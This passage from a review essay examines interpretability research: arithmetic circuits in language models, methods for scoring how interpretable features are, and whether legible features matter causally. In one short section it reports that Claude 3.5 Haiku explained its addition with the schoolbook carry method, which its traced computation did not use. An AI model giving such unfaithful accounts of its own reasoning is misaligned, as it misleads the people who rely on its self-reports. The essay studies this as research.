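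Further evidence supports the role of the neurons themselves. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that served all three formats. When a model failed in one format and succeeded in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one fixed more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The neurons also kept the same types of label across formats. However, the labels came from the same list as before, so this result shows that they are stable but could not have revealed a type of rule missing from the list.

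### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, using features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" to reach a total of about 92. The other path finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95.

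The last-digit feature also appears far from any plus sign. In one journal citation, it helps the model predict the year of volume 36, because the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the explanation is right.

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace contains nothing like this method, which is the one taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but learned to do them separately, without that guidance. Claude's answer is easy to follow and would convince almost anyone, but it isn't faithful. It is also a small warning for researchers, because both people and models trained on their writing would suggest the textbook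 algorithm first.

The tracing method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, follows the computation through a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components stand in for the original MLP layers. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. Anthropic does not report how much of Claude's overall accuracy on addition the two paths explain.

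### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

Papers still treat explanations of arithmetic in language models as rivals. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into algorithmic and heuristic camps, and *Close enough?* (2026) lists wave-like features, digit-by-digit circuits and the helix as separate findings.

Part of the disagreement is over vocabulary. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a digit rule in one account and responds to one angle on the circle with period 10 in the other. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 could equally be responding to part of a slower wave. Claude's two paths divide the work much as the table above does, with the slow circle giving the approximate size and the faster ones the last digit.

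*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Because it represents the months on a circle, the obvious guess, especially for anyone who knows the Clock, would have been that it turns the circle by six months. To show that the model was adding, the researchers copied activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems. In over 60% of cases, the model then output the predicted number or, for unexplained reasons, that number plus 100. Questions whose answer was March gave 3 or 15, depending on what the numbers in the question added up to, which shouldn't happen if the model had only turned the circle.

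In one layer, 28 neurons do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fall into separate groups, each computing the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. So a sparse set of specialised neurons, like those in the heuristic account, can produce the circles in the trigonometric account. Steering these circles changed the answers as predicted, but only when the circles were enlarged to ten times their normal size, so they probably aren't the whole mechanism.

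Nikankin and colleagues' removal experiments don't settle the matter either. In the small network that Yip and colleagues examined, every neuron has a preferred angle, and together the neurons approximate a single formula. Removing the neurons for one angle would mainly damage the sums near that angle, and a researcher could easily read this as the loss of one heuristic. We would therefore expect selective damage from either a bag of rules or a single algorithm divided among many neurons.

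The teams still disagree about whether one procedure covers all sums, but they partly tested different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99, and GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and a barer prompt, and GPT-J got only 23% of additions right. A method could work well on the smaller numbers and fail on the larger ones.

### Is a bag of heuristics a legible explanation too?

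Even the "bag of heuristics" explanation, which does without a textbook algorithm, includes only rules that a person can read, because researchers built the list from patterns they recognised. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for a way to find the rules without human bias. They found no clearly identifiable pattern in the 9% of important neurons they left unlabelled, and accept that these may also be part of the mechanism.

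The labels also lose detail where they fit. The list contains only certain ranges, so a neuron that responds when the second number is between 105 and 205 gets the label "between 100 and 200". For one subtraction neuron, the closest label on the list is "the answer is a multiple of 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most are 96, 192, 224, 288, 336, 384, 576, 608, 672 and 768. All ten are multiples of 16, and eight are multiples of 48. "Multiple of 16" isn't quite right either, since no neuron passed the 60% threshold for any divisor that large.

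The full bag of heuristics is much harder to understand than the individual heuristics in it. Each operation involves thousands of neurons, often with several labels each, and the answer depends on how strongly each neuron contributes. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones, the wrong ones had *more* matching heuristic neurons on average. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly larger for the right ones, but that total depends on exact strengths that the labels leave out, so someone who knew only the heuristics couldn't have predicted the errors.

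A more demanding test would replace each neuron's activation with the value its rule predicts and check whether the model can still add. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar test for the helix. They replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, and the model kept about 75% of its performance. Their formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, so the tidy picture of a turning clock also relies on much detail that nobody reads. The closest equivalent for heuristics comes from the Othello project. One version of its test gave each matching neuron its average activation for cases where the rule holds, and it failed in most layers.

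## How is it measured whether people can interpret a feature?

Nikankin and colleagues could use a program to label arithmetic neurons because the neurons' rules were easy to check, such as whether a sum ends in 5. Most features have no such check. To measure whether people can interpret a feature that responds to, say, dog snouts or legal language, researchers usually show someone examples that activate the feature, then ask them to predict which new examples will also activate it. An interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are. When there are thousands of features to test, a language model can make the predictions instead of a person.

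### Choosing between two images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people recruited online could interpret 767 units (single neurons or channels) from nine image models. Thirty people judged each unit. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and picked the one they thought would activate the unit more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

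Participants were right about 80% of the time when the reference images were photographs. They did worse with synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Larger models and larger training sets didn't help. Scores with photographs also didn't vary with the models' accuracy at classifying images, which ranged from about 60% to 85%.

The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. The units people understood well on the easy version weren't reliably the ones they understood on the harder versions. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the unit probably wasn't behaving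 differently on the harder photographs. Participants had learned what the most extreme images looked like, which is only a small part of what the unit responds to.

Participants can also answer correctly without any idea of what the unit detects, by noticing that one new photograph resembles the nine *least* activating images and choosing the other one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortcut helps in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the nine strongest images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about what it detects. If the shortcut didn't help, accuracy would have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

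With the proper reference images, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's own baseline and conclude that the ranking reverses, since ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 27 above. But if we divide each gain by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, both models come out at about 57%. It seems safest to conclude that we can't rank two models by a three-point gap on this test.

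### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then dropped the choice between two images. They trained SAEs on the last layer of six vision transformers, which are image models with the same basic architecture as language models. Two were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are pretrained for general use. CLIP and SigLIP were trained with the help of text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone. For each model, the researchers used the same 559 images and picked the three features that mattered most to classifying each image. They analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks.

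Participants saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps that marked where in each photograph the feature was active. In one task, they clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. To score a click, let p be the share of the photograph with lower activation than the clicked spot, and let m be the same share for a spot of average activation:

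s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

If a feature's activation is below average in 80% of a photograph, a click at the 90th percentile of activation scores 0.75 and a click at the 40th scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a click on a spot of average activation, although Colin and colleagues call it the chance level. Someone who clicked at random on this photograph would score 0.35 on average, so 0.5 is a stricter baseline for features that are active only in a small area.

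In the other task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. An image-and-text model then measured how well each description fitted the nine photographs ("plausibility"). Descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19, and the highest scores were around 0.35. The researchers also measured how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were ("agreement").

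| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 0.86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labelled images, smaller) | 0.80 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 0.80 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 0.71 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B did better on clicks, plausibility and agreement than all four foundation models, which are the same size. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, although they located its features least accurately and agreed on them least. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor measure of whether they do.

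None of the scores correlated significantly with how well the models classify images, divide them into regions or group the parts of an object. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability, but six models are too few to show this. Even the correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and dividing images into regions was not significant. All the correlations with classification and with dividing images were negative, so a trade-off between interpretability and capability remains possible.

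Two properties of the models did correlate with the click score, again across only six models. Features were easier to locate in models whose features were active in smaller areas (a correlation of 0.91) and in models that more closely matched human judgements of broad similarity, such as that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass (0.84). We would expect the second correlation if the score partly measures how closely a model's features follow categories people already have.

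Experiments with people are also expensive. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment at $12,000. It replaces the participants with a program that picks the new photograph that looks most like the reference images. The program's choices matched people's moderately well in the early layers of one network (up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance) and less well in later layers.

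### Letting a language model write and test the description

When the network under study processes text, a language model can both write the descriptions and test them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes the procedure. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) through GPT-2 XL, and for each neuron they showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations. GPT-4 wrote a short description. Then, given only the description and some text, it predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

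Most of the 307,200 neurons scored poorly, and fewer than 1% scored at least 0.8. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives the number above that threshold as 1,000, and another team counts 1,700.

Predicting every activation is slow, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced faster tests and applied them to SAE features. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 excerpts that activate it and 100 that don't. They drew the activating excerpts evenly from ten levels of activation strength, because descriptions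 based only on the strongest examples tend to fit those well but miss weaker ones.

Fuzzing scores correlated at 0.69 with people's ratings of the same descriptions, and detection scores at 0.59. This is decent agreement, but people rated how well a description fitted the excerpts in front of them, so their ratings don't measure how well it fits text they didn't see.

A high score shows that a particular language model, given the description, can separate examples in the test sample that activate the feature from those that don't. It doesn't show how well the description would work on ordinary text, where activating examples are rare, or on a different kind of text. It also doesn't show that training created the feature or that the network uses it.

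A low score is ambiguous too. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model output words to do with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because no simple description covers the inputs that activate it. A feature that tracks something without an English name would also score low, and the score would not distinguish it from noise. Paulo and colleagues suggest using average scores to detect poor SAEs. Anyone who chooses an SAE this way is using legibility as a tie-breaker, and will tend to favour SAEs whose features can be described in a sentence of English. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, reduces this risk by including automated interpretability as only one of several measures. Another is whether researchers can use the features to make a model unlearn something.

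### Rare features and false alarms

A description of a feature can score well on a balanced test even if most of the tokens it picks out are ones where the feature is inactive. Suppose the description is right about 90% of active examples and 90% of inactive ones, which gives it 90% accuracy on a balanced test. If the feature is active on only 0.5% of tokens, inactive tokens outnumber active ones by 199 to 1, so the description wrongly picks out about 22 inactive tokens for every active token it correctly identifies.

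| Test | Active | Inactive | Correctly predicted active | Wrongly predicted active | Share of positive predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 200 examples | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100,000 tokens, active on 0.5% | 500 | 99,500 | 450 | 9,950 | 4.3% |
| 100,000 tokens, active on 0.01% | 10 | 99,990 | 9 | 9,999 | 0.09% |

The last column is called precision. If the feature is active on a share π of tokens, and the description picks out a share r of the active tokens and wrongly includes a share f of the inactive ones, then

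precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The bottom row is plausible, since Paulo and colleagues say each SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts.

In the 0.5% case, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall from 10% to about 0.45% for half of the positive predictions to be right. A sample of 100 inactive examples is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if a description produces no false alarms in the sample, f could plausibly be 3%, and then only about 13% of its positive predictions would be right.

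How much this matters depends on how the label is used. If someone looks up the label when the feature is active, it will fit 90% of the time. But if they use the feature to detect the tokens that the label covers, they will miss about 96% of them.

Testing on ordinary text doesn't fix the problem if researchers measure plain accuracy. For a feature active on 0.5% of tokens, the prediction "never active" would be right 99.5% of the time. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes a check on the scoring methods themselves. It starts from a perfect label, removes half of the cases or adds as many wrong cases as there are correct ones, and tests whether the score falls. Whether a method passes depends on how common the concept is. For the same feature, adding the wrong cases lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.5%. A balanced test with 100 random inactive tokens would contain none of the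 wrong cases about 60% of the time, and the altered label would then get a perfect score.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, avoided this by starting from the description. They took 300 of Bills and colleagues' descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8, and had a language model list words that fitted each one. They put these words into sentences, and the neuron was active on them 64% of the time. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. They also searched a large body of text for whatever activated each neuron, and the descriptions covered 50% of what they found.

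Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions could score so well. A neuron that is active only on "2000" might have the label "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues' score used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones, which would hardly ever contain "2001". The label would therefore probably get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about half of what it names. Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between the original scores and their own. This is weaker evidence against the original scores than it seems, because all 300 descriptions came from the top of the scale and their original scores could barely vary.

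SAE features have the same problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the excerpts contain "Tom" only in that position, the description will probably leave out the condition. In an informal check with search patterns, about half the descriptions were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

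Random inactive examples also can't show whether a description fits one feature better than its neighbours. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features with human-written labels and warns that one label can describe many of them. Researchers can make the test harder by choosing inactive examples on which a similar feature is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this and uses separate articles for writing and testing the descriptions. Scores may still miss other faults. According to *DECODE* (2026), sorting one SAE's features by score alone put most of the features with noisy activations in the "well-explained" group.

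### The same neuron on different text

The choice of text can change the description as well as the score. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The neuron seemed to respond to the meanings of songs when the sentences were questions from Quora, to historical events with dates when they came from Wikipedia, and to people taking things out of pockets and briefcases when they came from novels. Someone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

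Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets, but also in 82% of the sets from random directions in activation space. Across four text collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

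They attribute this mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction change with the collection. A readable pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the direction to represent anything. It is less surprising that neurons did no better than random directions, because these neurons are just coordinates of the layer's final output, where no activation function distinguishes the axes from other directions.

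The text also affects which features get a score. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, but only 1% were never active when the text was closer to the SAE's training data. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that the choice of text introduces a small selection bias, because features that are too rarely active in it drop out of the comparison.

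### Autoencoders trained on random networks

If interpretability scores measure what a network has learned, they should be much lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to the trained models and to versions with random weights, then used a language model to describe and score 100 features from each SAE.

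In the larger models, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks were similar. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and other researchers had earlier found that such scores distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then dropped almost to chance, which shows that the method doesn't give every feature a high score.

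The scores are probably high because a random network still gives each word its own consistent input, and its layers scramble this information without destroying it. An SAE can then recover features such as "the word *return*", which are easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues point out that such a description might even be faithful, since preserving the structure of the input is roughly what a random network does. However, the legibility comes from the text rather than from training.

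Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. An average interpretability score misses this difference, because a feature for one word and a feature for an abstract idea can both be perfectly predictable.

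Heap and colleagues stress that they don't claim SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. They recommend routinely scoring a randomised version of the network as a baseline, so that readers can see how much of a score the text and the architecture could produce without any learning.

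## Do features that people can interpret matter more to the network?

A randomised baseline shows how much of an interpretability score depends on training, but not whether the network uses the feature. Testing that requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output. If interpretable features consistently had larger effects, a preference for legible explanations would also lead researchers to the parts that matter most. The evidence that interpretable features have larger effects is weak, and much of it concerns slightly different questions.

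### Class-selective units in image networks

The early tests used class selectivity, a rough stand-in for legibility, since a unit that responds only to dogs is easy to name. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) calculated it for each unit as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 8 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network became.

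Selective units mattered no more than the others. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

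But class selectivity can miss features that people find easy to name. An edge detector responds to pictures of every class, so its class selectivity is close to zero. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test selectivity for features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) mentions a study in which removing units tuned to edges at a particular angle did more damage than removing less tuned ones. The negative result in early layers may therefore have more to do with class selectivity than with legibility.

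Removing single units can also mislead when several units carry the same information, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of all units. In a network trained on 200 classes of small photographs, a moderate penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried, and the largest setting reduced it to about 25%.

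Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had kept their class detectors but spread each one over several units, like the rotated cat and car axes. They searched for the most selective combinations of units and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. So the networks could largely do without class detectors until close to the output. An ordinary network may still use the detectors it has, because a network trained under a penalty may learn a different method.

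The correlations are also weak because overall accuracy can hide what a unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units matter a great deal for particular classes. The units were clearly more specialised than random directions in the same activation space, but their advantage for overall accuracy was small. Leavitt and Morcos add that removing a unit can improve accuracy on some classes and reduce it on others, and that the class it harms isn't always the one the unit responds to, so removing a "dog" unit may harm a class other than dogs.

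### Detecting an input and changing the output

People can interpret a language model feature from the text that activates it or from the words it makes more likely. Automated descriptions usually rely on the activating text alone. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both for 100 SAE features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models.

They started with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to a feature's direction to list the tokens that the direction favours, and kept the top 20. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For its output score, they amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and measured how probable the highest-ranked token from the list became.

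In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both. For example, a feature in layer 8 activates on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

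A description based on activating text would be accurate for the "primary" feature but would still mislead anyone who expected steering to produce that word. However, a feature with a low output score can still be important. Amplifying the "primary" feature enough did change the output, but not towards the tokens on its list. In the middle layers, both scores were low, and Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles. Some may have large effects on later layers that don't correspond to any readable list of words. The output score therefore also favours legible features, since it measures whether a feature has an effect that people can predict from such a list.

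Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes steering two to three times better on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Much of this improvement came from rerunning the test:

| Layer of Gemma-2-9B | AxBench's published score | Rerun, all features | Rerun, output score at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

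Filtering improved the score over the unfiltered results by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. This is a useful gain, but asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

### Ninety autoencoders

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared interpretability and steering more directly. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 16,384 features, and the number active on each token ranged from about 50 at the sparsest level to about 820 at the densest.

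For each SAE, they had a language model describe 100 features and test each description on 14 short pieces of text. The average accuracy was the SAE's interpretability score. They also steered the model with these features. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the feature's concept (C), how well it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

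steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three ratings is zero, the whole score is zero.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Over all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.30. This means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

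| Active features per token | τ, interpretability and steering score | Pairs in the same order | τ, interpretability and gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.05 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.16 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.01 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.05 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% | −0.01 |
| All 90 SAEs | 0.30 | 65% | −0.07 |

Each row except the last covers only 15 SAEs, and only one of the six steering correlations, 0.54, is statistically significant by itself. Each set of 15 has five SAEs from each of the three language models, so if one model is both easier to steer and easier to describe, that alone would produce a positive correlation. Within single models, τ was 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31, but those figures mix different levels of sparsity.

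All these correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable features within an SAE steer better. Suppose one SAE has two features with interpretability scores of 0.7 and 0.9 and steering scores of 0.3 and 0.1. A second SAE has two features with interpretability scores of 0.8 and 1.0 and steering scores of 0.5 and 0.3. The second SAE has higher average interpretability (0.9 against 0.8) and a higher average steering score (0.4 against 0.2), but within each SAE the more interpretable feature steers worse.

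The steering score also depends on legibility, because C measures how well the text expresses a named concept. If a feature has a strong effect that doesn't match its description, C is zero and so is the steering score. A bad description can therefore lower both the interpretability score and the steering score, even if the feature strongly affects the network's output. Some of the correlation of 0.30 probably comes from this overlap, so the correlation between interpretability and causal importance itself could well be lower.

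Wang and colleagues then tried to find the best features for steering. They amplified each feature on a neutral prompt and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Selecting features that caused large changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B. This method also beat selection by Arad and colleagues' output score in all three models. It uses no description of the feature, which is some evidence that a feature's effect is a better guide to steering than its label.

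After this selection, the correlation with interpretability was −0.07, and Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because it relates an SAE's interpretability to its *gain* from selection, as a percentage of its original steering score. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100%, although it steers better both before and after. If more interpretable SAEs start with higher steering scores, their percentage gains will tend to be smaller for this reason alone. The interpretability score is also still the average for the SAE's 100 features. The correlation therefore shows that interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection, but not whether the selected features are easy or hard to interpret.

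### Effects that change with the context

Steering tests usually assume that a feature pushes the output in the same direction wherever it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues checked this in one layer of Gemma-2-2B (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026). They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how each removal changed the scores of all possible next tokens.

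Some of the features came from tasks that require the model to copy or look up something in the prompt. In one task, the prompt shows which label goes with which trigger words, and the model must label a new list of words. The researchers selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples. Removing nine of them from one SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average, so the selected features matter for the task as a group.

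The features selected across the copying and lookup tasks rarely had a consistent effect on the output. Of the 239 features, only three pushed the output in one constant direction, and three more had effects confined to a few directions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 fit none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues had defined. An inconsistent effect makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, since it has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" in another.

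A constant direction was also rare for features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data had one, although 14% to 36% had some simpler structure, depending on the SAE.

Hoang and colleagues' results show that causal importance is hard to measure with the usual tests, but not whether legible features matter more, because the study didn't measure interpretability. People might easily understand a feature described as "repeats the word that followed last time", but the feature doesn't promote any particular word. Arad and colleagues' output score would probably miss it, because the prompt "In my experience," contains nothing to copy. A low steering score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is unimportant.

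### Predicting the effect of a change from activations

Researchers often choose features because their activations correlate with some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why this can pick features that don't affect the output. Suppose two activations, p and q, are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on q. Then p predicts the output perfectly, but changing p alone has no effect.

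If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on the observed text, statistics computed from that text provably can't determine the effect, not even whether it is positive or negative. Interpretability scores have the same limitation because they come from activations on ordinary text. The scores may still correlate with effects in practice, but researchers have to establish this by experiment.

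Guo and colleagues compared predictions from a linear probe with predictions from the output's gradients, using four pairs of language models and SAEs on eleven tasks. For features chosen by one common kind of score, the typical effect predicted from gradients was only 3% to 5% as large as the probe predicted, and small steering experiments closely matched the gradients. When the researchers removed single features, the gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases where the removal had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

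Those last figures count a prediction of zero as wrong, which makes the probe look worse than a coin toss. In these cases the probe mainly fails by missing the effect. It often predicts no change because it reads only the final position in the prompt, and many features are active only at earlier positions.

The choice of score also affects which features researchers find. In an example Guo and colleagues picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature ranked first by association with the task barely changed this probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores isn't the best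 approach.

### How far can a rating stand in for causal role?

A high interpretability score is decent evidence about when a feature is active, within the limits of the test text, and it can help researchers choose which features to examine first. On the present evidence, it shouldn't count as evidence that the network relies on the feature. The strongest evidence for a link is Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.30, but it compares whole SAEs and uses an outcome that partly includes legibility. Arad and colleagues cite Paulo and colleagues for a weak *negative* correlation between causal role and descriptions based on activations. Neither result is strong enough to justify treating hard-to-describe features as unimportant.

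Wang and colleagues could take a first step with the data they have. Both of their scores appear to use the same 100 features from each SAE, so they could compare up to 9,000 individual features. A more decisive experiment would also need a measure of effect that doesn't depend on the description:

1. Sample about 1,000 features from one SAE, including both common and rare ones.
2. Rate each feature on about 200 new pieces of text, including some that activate a similar feature. With only 14 pieces, the score of a feature whose true accuracy is 85% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 200, this falls to about 2.5.
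3. Remove each feature wherever it is active and measure the change in the model's predictions for all tokens. A standard measure is the sum of p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)) over every token t, where p and q are the probabilities before and after the removal.
4. As a control, move the activations by the same distance in a random direction. This separates the importance of the feature from the size of the change.
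5. Repeat the removal together with the most similar features, in case they can replace one another.
6. Correlate ratings with effects among features that are active about equally often, then repeat the experiment in other layers and models.

A sample of 1,000 features would probably detect a correlation as small as 0.1 between legibility ratings and importance to the network. If the correlation were clearly positive in most layers and models, researchers could use the ratings as a rough filter for importance. If it were near zero, they would have to measure the features' effects separately, however readable the features were. If it were negative, choosing legible features would tend to lead researchers away from the ones that matter most.

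Researchers should test whether a feature matters to the network separately from whether it does what its description suggests. For the second test, they could give a judge the description and two lists of tokens, one with the tokens most affected by removing the feature and one with those most affected by removing a different feature, and ask which list fits the description. A feature could then count as important even if nobody could match its description to its effects.

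## What can comparative psychology teach about human-centred bias in interpretation?

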